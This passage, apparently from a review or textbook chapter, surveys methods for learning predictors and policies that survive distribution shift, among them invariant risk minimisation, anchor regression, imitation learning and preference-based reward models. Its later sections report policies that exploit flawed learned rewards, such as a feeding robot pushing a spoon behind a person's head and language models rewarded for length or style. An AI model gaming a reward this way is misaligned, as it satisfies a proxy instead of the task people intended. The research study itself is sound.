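The penalty removed most of the network's reliance on colour without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. However, the comparison gave the new method an advantage. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues trained many networks with random settings and kept the one with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. An analyst with no data from the new environment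 can't choose a network this way.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings and a squared-error loss. The penalty still clearly beat pooled training overall. But when they used only the training data to choose among the penalised networks, the chosen network did worse in the test than a constant prediction. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that the method, run with the original code, did no better than pooled training on a different version of the coloured digits with two colours for each label, although a network trained on grey images solved the task.

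### Too few environments

The first theoretical problem is with the constraint itself, and it remains even with unlimited data and no approximation. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with a label of 1 or −1, some stable features and some unstable ones. Each feature is normally distributed with a mean proportional to the label, and for the unstable features the constant of proportionality depends on the environment.

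Suppose two unstable features, A and B, each have variance 1. In the first hospital, the mean of A equals the label and the mean of B is 0. In the second, the mean of A is 0 and the mean of B equals the label. The sum A + B has the same relation to the label in both hospitals, with a mean equal to the label and a variance of 2. A representation made of the stable features and A + B therefore meets the constraint. It also predicts better than the stable features alone, so the method selects it. In a third hospital, where the mean of A is minus the label and the mean of B is 0, the sum's relation to the label is reversed.

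If the third hospital had been in the training data, no weighted sum of A and B would have passed. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the observed data are a linear function of the features and the representation is also linear. With more environments than unstable dimensions, the method finds the best stable predictor, apart from degenerate cases. With as many environments or fewer, the solution uses unstable features whenever the environments' means are linearly independent. A predictor that uses only unstable features can have lower training error than the best stable one.

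Images can have hundreds of unstable dimensions, but few datasets have hundreds of environments. Fewer environments can be enough if they change the data only in restricted ways, as in the example with v, where two sufficed. Arjovsky and colleagues ran simulations of this kind with ten stable dimensions, ten unstable ones and three environments. Their method recovered the stable coefficients more accurately than pooled regression or invariant causal prediction did.

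Kamath and colleagues give a more favorable result for data with a finite number of possible inputs and outcomes. If the probabilities are analytic functions (a strong form of smoothness) of whatever distinguishes the environments, almost any two environments are enough to rule out every representation that isn't invariant. This is because finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and each unstable grouping would match across the two environments only by coincidence. Continuous features like A and B can be combined in infinitely many ways, so some unstable combination usually does match.

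### Far from the training data

Neural networks compute nonlinear representations, and for these Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more worrying result. They construct a representation that looks almost perfectly invariant in training but behaves like pooled training in a new environment:

1. Draw a ball around the centre of the unstable features in each training environment, for each label, large enough to hold nearly all of the records.
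2. Inside the balls, output only the stable features.
3. Outside them, output everything, and use the predictor that pooled training would have chosen.

With many dimensions, the balls contain almost every record. If there are 1,000 unstable dimensions with variance 1, a typical record lies about 32 units from its centre. The paper's bound implies that balls with a radius of 39 exclude fewer than one record in ten trillion. The penalty for this representation is therefore negligible, and no realistic dataset would distinguish it from a truly stable one.

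If a new environment's centre is far enough from the centres of all the training environments, nearly every record falls outside the balls, so the model relies on the unstable features. If the relation of those features to the label is also reversed, the model can be wrong more than 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't fundamentally improve on pooled training for nonlinear data. The method works when the training environments cover the range of possible ones, but pooled training should also work in that case.

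The theorem shows that such a representation exists, not that a network would learn it. The penalty did help on the coloured digits, but that test was easy in one respect, because there are only two colours. A green 7 in the test looks like the green 7s in training, and only the proportions change. The theorem applies to new environments with inputs unlike any in training, such as images from a scanner that no training hospital had.

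### What the penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which appears even when data is unlimited and every input occurs in training. The penalty checks only whether rescaling the prediction would improve it, and some predictions pass this check without being invariant.

They reduce the coloured digits to two binary inputs, the digit and the colour, with labels of 1 and −1. The digit now matches the label 90% of the time. The colour fails to match it 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. Consider the cases in which the digit points to label 1:

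| | Colour agrees with the digit | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Mean label, first training environment | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Mean label, second training environment | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Mean label, test environment | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Prediction from pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| Prediction that the penalty favours | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Truly invariant prediction | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The prediction in the second-to-last row is slightly too high in both training environments when colour and digit agree, and too low when they disagree. Shrinking all the predictions would correct the first error but worsen the second. In each environment the two effects cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero. This prediction also has a lower training error than the invariant one, so the method chooses it.

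In the test environment, half the mean squared error is 0.18 for the invariant prediction, 0.28 for pooled training and 0.38 for the method with the strongest possible penalty. The penalty has increased the reliance on colour. All three predict the same share of labels correctly, because all three follow the digit when it conflicts with the colour, but their predictions differ in confidence.

Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. The condition for a zero penalty is linear in the probability that the colour doesn't match, so a prediction that meets it at two values of this probability meets it at all of them. The method would keep choosing the same prediction however many environments we added with mismatch rates below 28%.

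Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on coloured digits with these probabilities. The penalised networks did about as badly as the pooled ones, but no worse. The penalty did more visible harm in a variant that processed colour and shape separately, which is closer to the two-input model.

The method can also fail on finite samples. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the digit fails to match the label 25% of the time in each of three environments, and the exact version of the method finds the right predictor. But if the probabilities shift by half a percentage point or less, as they would in an ordinary sample, the only predictor with zero penalty in all three environments is one that always outputs 0. A moderate λ avoids this, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

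### Anchor regression

Pooled training relies on new environments resembling the old ones, while full invariance is meant for changes of any size. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) lets the analyst choose a point between these two extremes.

An anchor is a recorded variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as the hospital a record came from. If the anchor is the hospital, the method fits a linear regression that minimises

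(variance of the errors within hospitals) + γ × (mean squared value of the hospitals' average errors)

When γ is 1, this is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. A larger γ forces the average error towards zero in every hospital. As γ grows without limit, the result approaches an instrumental variables estimate, which uses only the variation that the anchor causes. If the anchor affects the outcome only through the features and is unrelated to hidden variables, this estimate is the causal effect.

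In the paper's example, the anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability and H is a hidden variable. H and both noises are standard normal:

- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

Here the coefficient that minimises the objective is (γ + 4)/(γ + 2), which falls from 5/3 for least squares to the causal effect of 1. Suppose a new environment sets the anchor's contribution to X at some fixed value, the shift. The mean squared errors are then:

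| Coefficient of X | No shift | Shift of 2 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 (least squares, γ = 1) | 3.2 | 5.0 | 14.3 |
| 1.29 (γ = 5) | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 1.00 (causal effect) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient has the same error whatever the shift, but it has the lowest error of the three only when the shift is large. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models, anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as those the anchor caused in the training data, and up to √γ times as large. In the example, γ = 5 covers shifts of up to about 2.2.

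The guarantee also holds if the anchor affects the hidden variables or the outcome directly, which would invalidate both invariant causal prediction and instrumental variables. But the coefficients may not be causal effects. The analyst also has to decide how large a shift to prepare for, and can't determine this from the training data.

Anchor regression protects against changes in the variables' levels but not in how they are related. In the running example, the environment changes the sign of the relation between X1 and U but leaves every mean at 0. A linear prediction of either action's reward therefore has an average error of 0 in every hospital, whatever its coefficients. The second term is then 0, so anchor regression gives the same answer as pooling for every γ.

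### Sequential decisions

A robot's action changes the situation in which the robot next acts, unlike an action in a contextual bandit. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The aim is to maximise the return, the total reward over time.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) studies environments that share hidden states, rewards and dynamics but produce different observations, for example because the camera angle changes. It assumes that each observation determines the state exactly. Even then, a network trained on pooled data from a few environments can fail in a new one, because it may rely on backgrounds that are different there.

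Choosing actions over time requires knowing more than the direct causes of the reward. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but what happens next also depends on their velocities. When the variables are known and the relations are linear, Zhang and colleagues therefore run invariant causal prediction repeatedly, looking first for causes of the reward, then for causes of those causes, until they find nothing new. They apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of variables.

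For images, the method uses two networks. One extracts a state that all environments share, and the other extracts whatever is specific to each. Their outputs are combined to predict the next image. A classifier is trained to identify the environment from the shared state, and the first network is trained to prevent this.

This last step makes the *distribution* of the representation the same in every environment, whereas invariant risk minimisation does this for the representation's relation to the outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that matching distributions can remove useful features, since stable causes may be more common in some environments than in others. For example, if one robot works mostly on slopes, a representation that records slope can be used to tell which robot it is, so this step may remove slope even if it is a stable cause.

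Zhang and colleagues trained the method on simulated robots in two environments, then tested it with new backgrounds, camera angles or misleading extra variables. It had lower errors than pooled training in each case. They also tried the gradient penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues, but learning with it was slow and it was hard to tune. All the environments were built to fit the method's assumptions, so the tests show that it can find a shared state when there is one.

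In *Invariant Policy Optimization*, Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) apply the original principle to actions instead of predictions. They look for a representation on which the same rule for choosing actions is optimal in every training environment. In tests on a control problem, a grid world and a simulated robot opening doors, the learned policies did better in new environments than policies from standard policy-gradient training.

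*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced 11 test environments for methods of this kind, including versions of CartPole with added misleading features. The paper's own algorithm closed at least 99.8% of the performance gap that these features caused. But the algorithm is built to ignore the misleading features, so the result measures how much an agent gains from knowing which features to ignore, not how well it can do the harder task of finding them from the data.

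### Comparisons with pooled training

Most of these tests used data that researchers had altered to contain an unstable feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had helped to propose invariant risk minimisation the year before, compared the methods under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They built DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets with several environments each, and ran nine algorithms on it with three ways of choosing the settings. Carefully implemented pooled training matched or beat the best results on every dataset.

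They also argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The coloured digits show why the rule matters. On new images from the training environments, a network that follows colour is right about 85% of the time, and one that follows the digit is right at most 75% of the time. An analyst who picks the settings with the highest accuracy will therefore set the penalty close to zero. Holding out one of the two training environments doesn't help, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both.

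When a network is trained on images, it is unclear which features it has used. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) therefore used tabular data, where a researcher can select the features by hand. They collected 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several environments. For each task, they used background knowledge to pick the features that cause the outcome, then compared models trained on these features with models trained on all the features.

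The models that used all features were more accurate than the causal models, both in the training environments and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when applied to a new environment. Methods designed for new environments did no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

This is the most direct evidence against restricting a model to causal features. It agrees with the running example, where dropping the unstable feature X1 helps only if X1 loses most of its predictive value. The 16 tasks suggest that ordinary differences between places or groups are rarely large enough to cause such a loss.

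The study is a limited test of the methods in earlier sections for two reasons. First, the researchers chose the causal features by judgement, and a set of causes need not be invariant, while an invariant set can include features that are not causes. Second, they measured predictive accuracy, but a policy depends on the difference between the actions' rewards being stable. A feature can predict the outcome well in every environment without helping to choose an action.

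### Whether the benchmarks contain the right shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that most popular benchmarks can't show the benefit of removing unstable features, because the unstable features in them don't change enough to do harm.

If we plot many models by their accuracy in the training environments and in a new one, the points often lie close to a rising line, so the models that do best in training also tend to do best in the new environment. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a benchmark tests for reliance on unstable features, and show that a strong rising line should not appear when those conditions hold. Most of the benchmarks they examine have such a line, which suggests that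 these benchmarks do not test for that reliance.

The coloured digits make the argument concrete. Take models that follow the colour for some share of the images and the digit for the rest. The more a model follows colour, the higher its accuracy in training. Whether that helps in a new environment depends on how often the colour matches the label there:

| Colour matches the label in the new environment | Accuracy when following the digit | Accuracy when following the colour | Direction of the line |
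|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% | Rising |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | Flat |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | Falling |
| 10% | 75% | 10% | Falling steeply |

Colour's relation to the label is unstable in the first row too, since colour matched the label 85% of the time in the pooled training data, but pooled training is still the better choice. A benchmark full of such cases would make invariance look useless, even if invariance would prevent a severe failure in the last row.

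The argument is sound as a criticism of the benchmarks, but the line depends on which models we plot. Suppose we trained twenty networks on grey images, some good at reading digits and some bad. Each would be about as accurate in the test as in training, so together they would form a nearly perfect rising line, even though the coloured digits contain the shift that Salaudeen and colleagues want. A rising line therefore counts against a benchmark only if the models differ in how much they rely on the unstable feature.

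The argument explains why a good method might fail to stand out on DomainBed, but not the failures that Kamath and colleagues found, because those occur on data where the colour's relation to the label reverses. An analyst with a particular problem also needs to know how common such reversals are. If nearly every benchmark drawn from real data lacks them, that may be because researchers chose convenient datasets, or because harmful reversals are rare. The tabular results give some support to the second explanation, at least for predictions from surveys and administrative records.

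An average over benchmarks shouldn't much reassure an analyst who has reason to expect a reversal, such as one caused by a change of laboratory equipment. The case for invariance depends on knowing what could change, which a benchmark score can't tell the analyst.

### Single environments and pretrained models

Some newer methods don't need data from multiple environments. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, assume that a network trained in the ordinary way has learned the unstable feature. They use its predictions to select a balanced subset of the data, in which each predicted label occurs equally often with each true label. The feature that the first network used then doesn't help a second network, trained on this subset, to predict the label. Li and Xie report better results than existing methods on coloured digits and on Waterbirds, a set of bird images with misleading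 backgrounds.

The method depends on the assumption that the first network relies on the unstable clue. In the original coloured digits, colour is the stronger clue, so the first network relies on it, and balancing leaves the digit as the only useful clue. In Kamath and colleagues' version, the digit is the stronger clue, so balancing removes the digit's relation to the label instead. The second network then learns to rely on colour, which is right only 10% of the time in the test. Li and Xie propose a way to check the assumption, but it requires extra information about the environments.

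A more common approach today is to start from a model already trained on a very large collection of images. In theory, this should reduce the need for invariance methods. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that pooled training works when the training environments cover the possible ones, and images from across the web cover far more of them than four or five curated datasets do.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) divided the DomainBed images by how well a pretrained model already matched each image to the name of its class. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method they tested struggled on the rest, including those designed for new environments. Much of the recent progress on these benchmarks therefore seems to come from better pretraining, and it doesn't extend to images that the pretraining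 failed to cover, such as those from an unusual medical device.

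## Testing a feature by running a different policy

The tests in earlier sections use data already collected under another policy. A decision-maker can also run a new policy and record the outcomes. These records come from the policy of interest, so they need no weights, and they can include actions that never appear in the earlier data. If the new policy chooses actions at random, no hidden variable can influence the choice.

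In the earlier example without overlap, every patient with Z = 1 got action 1 and every other patient got action 0. Doctors could separate the effects of Z and the action by choosing the action with a coin flip for the next few hundred patients. But if the action, not Z, affects success, each patient with Z = 1 who gets action 0 has a 30% chance of success instead of 70%.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) lists driving, lending and medical treatment among the areas where such trials can be costly, dangerous or impossible. The driving, robot and game experiments below therefore took place in simulation.

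### Imitation learning and the brake light

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains it to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a network that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. A driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, so the light predicts braking well, and the network learns to brake only when the light is on. When the network controls the car, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network never starts braking. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network learns to brake for pedestrians instead, and drives well.

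Testing the network on more recordings of the expert would not reveal the problem, because the light predicts braking in those too. The relation breaks only when a different policy is driving.

The brake light example is made up, but de Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V. A network that also received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions on held-out data better than one that didn't. But it drove only about half as far (145 against 269 on the study's distance measure) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though the collision counts varied a lot.

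Independence tests on the recordings can't reliably find the right features either. In MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the expert used two features. The researchers added the previous action as a third. Each of the three carried between 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the expert's next action, but less than 0.03 bits when the previous state and action were held fixed. A standard algorithm would therefore conclude that none of them influenced the expert. This happens because the previous state and action determine the current features, which violates the faithfulness assumption.

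### Searching for the right features

De Haan and colleagues instead run policies that use different features and compare the results. With n features there are 2^n subsets, too many to train a policy for each, so they train one network for all of them. For each training example, they pick a random subset, set the other features to zero and give the network an extra input that marks which features were kept. After training, the network can imitate the expert with any subset.

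The search for the best subset works as follows:

1. Pick a subset and run its policy for one episode, such as one drive or one game.
2. Record the return, the total reward for the episode.
3. Regress the returns so far on which features each policy used, and favour features with high coefficients when picking the next subset.

Suppose a car scores 10 if its policy uses only pedestrians, 4 if it uses pedestrians and the brake light, and 0 otherwise. A regression on these four scores gives pedestrians a coefficient of 7 and the light a coefficient of −3, so the method keeps pedestrians and drops the light. With n features, the regression has only n + 1 coefficients, so it can need far fewer runs than there are subsets. But it assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, which may be a poor approximation when features are useful only in combination.

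If the returns aren't available but the expert is, the method can query the expert about what to do in the situations where the policies for different subsets differ most, since those answers are the most informative. It then favours the subsets whose policies match the answers.

### Results on control tasks and games

The researchers tested the method on MountainCar, Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the features, or drew it on the screen as a small symbol. This information made ordinary imitation worse in every task. In Pong, the network with the symbol predicted held-out actions better than the one without it, but scored lower when it played.

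On MountainCar and Hopper, the search identified the correct features, and its policy performed nearly as well as one trained without the misleading feature. The search needed only tens of episodes, although Hopper's 14 features have 16,384 possible subsets. GAIL, a method that trains an imitator by comparing its behaviour with the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which served as the features. The policy found by the search performed as well as the policy trained without the symbol in two games, and better than ordinary imitation in the third.

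Asking the expert worked less well. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, and used far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the imitator gets into. But it didn't help on the Atari games, probably because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

The method also needs features that separate what the expert used from what the expert ignored. Mixing the three MountainCar features by rotating them lowered the average return after 30 episodes from −137 to −145. With 20 expert queries instead of the episodes, the return fell from −140 to −165.

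These results show that running policies can reveal a misleading feature that recordings can't. However, the researchers planted the feature themselves, and the search requires running bad policies to find out that they are bad, which with a real car would mean letting it fail to brake.

Later methods try to avoid this burden. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the misleading variable, which lets the imitator learn from recordings alone. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the system's starting state and use the results to decide which features to hide from the imitator. Their method needs no rewards or further help from the expert, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a feature that influenced the expert.

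### Rewards learned from preferences

Often nobody can write down a reward for a task, but people can say which of two attempts they prefer. Researchers then train a reward model, a network that gives each attempt a score r, so that the probability of preferring attempt B to attempt A is

exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A policy then learns by reinforcement learning, using the model's scores as its reward.

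Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. The researchers used each task's true reward to generate preferences but hid it from the reward model. They produced attempts of varying quality by making an expert policy act at random some of the time. They trained the model on all 52,326 possible pairs of 324 attempts and tested it on pairs from 60 other attempts.

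| Task | Preferences predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave the bad policy a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward, so the learning algorithm did not cause the failure. In the reaching task, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the other scored 3.4.

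The feeding task shows how a model can predict well and still be wrong. Let d be the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. Ignoring the other parts of the task, the true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon stayed in front, where −|d| equals d. A model that scores attempts by d therefore perfectly predicts preferences between those attempts. But a policy that maximises d moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, which is what the robot learned to do.

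Optimisation is a demanding test of a learned reward, because the reward model learns from the behaviour of one set of policies and reinforcement learning then searches for whatever new behaviour the model scores highest. If a feature correlates with the reward only in the recorded attempts, and the policy can increase it without doing the task, the search is likely to find behaviour that does so. In the reaching task, faster joint movement correlated with slightly higher reward in the data. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin at speeds far outside the recorded range, so a small error in the model became a large one.

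Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between learned and true rewards on different data. In the feeding task, a reward model trained on noisy preferences was closer to the true reward on the recorded attempts than one trained on perfect preferences (0.136 against 0.165). The order reversed on the behaviour that arose during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130), so an analyst with only the recorded attempts would have picked the model that was less accurate on that behaviour.

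A poor result doesn't show which feature caused it. To find out, the researchers examined how the score responded to each input and retrained the model without suspect features. In the reaching task, removing joint angles and speeds greatly improved the policy. In the feeding task this didn't help, because the spoon's position is a real cause of the reward and the model had only learned its effect incorrectly. Leaving out real causes made results worse. When the feeding model had no information about what happened to the food, success fell from 97% to 4%.

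Two obvious remedies failed. The first penalised the policy for straying from the recorded behaviour, but the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. The second repeatedly collected preferences about the policy's latest behaviour and retrained both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the model still predicted preferences well and the policy still performed poorly. The problem doesn't arise in every task. For a simulated running robot whose reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs, the larger datasets gave a roughly correct reward.

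A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game where the coin is always on the right during training. Agents can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

### The length and style of a response

Developers also use reward models to train language models. The prompt corresponds to the features and the response to the action, and the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. If people tended to prefer longer responses in the data, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model then learns to write longer responses.

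Length differs from the features in a contextual bandit because it doesn't exist until the model has chosen its response. A test policy can ignore a patient's weight, but every policy produces responses of some length. Researchers therefore edit the length or style of responses instead of simulating a policy that ignores it. They try to keep everything else the same and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. They can score as many versions of a response as they like, whereas a patient can receive only one dose.

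This kind of test measures what the reward model rewards, not what people want. An effect of length isn't necessarily an error, since a longer answer may contain more useful detail.

The main difficulty is changing only the feature being tested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite responses and found that it also made unrequested changes, such as correcting typos. To show the effect, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When they had the model rewrite it to begin with a consonant, the model also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. It looked as if beginning with a vowel had lowered its score by 2 points.

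The solution is to rewrite the review a second time, so that it begins with a vowel again, and compare the two rewrites. Both are free of typos and scored −5.6, so the first letter has no effect. The correction works if the unwanted changes are the same on average in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the property being tested.

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models. They found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses gives, so they think the reported bias towards length may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. They did not examine how these effects influence a language model trained on the scores.

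Edits can also test explanations of a reward model's choices. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to suggest why one response scored higher than another. It then added the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the edit should raise the lower score and reduce the higher one. Most of the explanations sounded plausible but failed this test. Both changes occurred for only 38% to 48% of the trained model's suggestions, depending on the models involved, and for 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

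Checking both directions partly protects against unwanted changes. If every rewrite also polishes the text and so raises the score by a fixed amount, an explanation passes only if the suggested behaviour changes the score by more than that amount.

### Training reward models on edited responses

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on edited responses. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites responses to make them better or worse in one of these qualities. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also trains on pairs of responses matched with an unrelated question and labeled "tie", which teaches it to ignore style when neither response answers the question.

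The approach assumes that these qualities would keep the same relation to the reward if the labellers or the source of responses changed, while style might not. Invariant sets rely on a similar assumption, but here the researchers have a language model judge which qualities are stable and do not test whether they are.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons, and from 77.5% to 87.1% on safety questions. The new model was also more accurate than competing models on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that shouldn't affect the ranking. But on difficult chat questions, the method did worse than an earlier one in three of six comparisons.

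*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to decide how much weight to give each training pair. Before training, simple rules produce versions of each preferred response with different formatting, wording or tone. During training, a pair gets less weight whenever swapping in these versions greatly changes the reward model's preference. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests for reliance on style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a small model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one.

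When Liu and colleagues measured this sensitivity only once, before training, the small model's accuracy fell to 38.5%, probably because it had not yet learned the shortcuts that the method is meant to detect. They warn that their rules may sometimes remove useful content. They tested only the reward models, not language models trained with them.

### From the reward model to the policy

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the reward from the first. An opposing network is trained to predict people's preferences from the second part, and training removes from that part whatever information makes the prediction possible.

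In one experiment, the researchers added a polite opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones. If the phrase appears independently in each response, a model that uses only the phrase, and guesses when both responses or neither contain it, is right 80% of the time. The standard reward model was right about 71% of the time on unaltered data, so the phrase was the stronger clue, as colour was in the coloured digits example. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of response. The standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

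The researchers also used four reward models to train language models to solve maths problems. Before this training, the language model solved 66.9% of the test problems.

| Reward model | Comparisons judged correctly | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points behind the standard model at judging comparisons, but the language model trained with it was far worse after training than before. As with the robots, accuracy on recorded comparisons did little to predict the result of optimising a policy for the score.

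Maths problems have known answers, so researchers can measure a policy's true performance. For open-ended conversation, Yang and colleagues used another language model to compare responses. It picked the CausalRM policy's response in 55% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 12%, and the rest were ties. Such a judge may have some of the same biases as the reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) acknowledges this about its own evaluation. If the judge and the reward model both rate a certain style more highly, a policy that has learned to exploit that style will look like an improvement.
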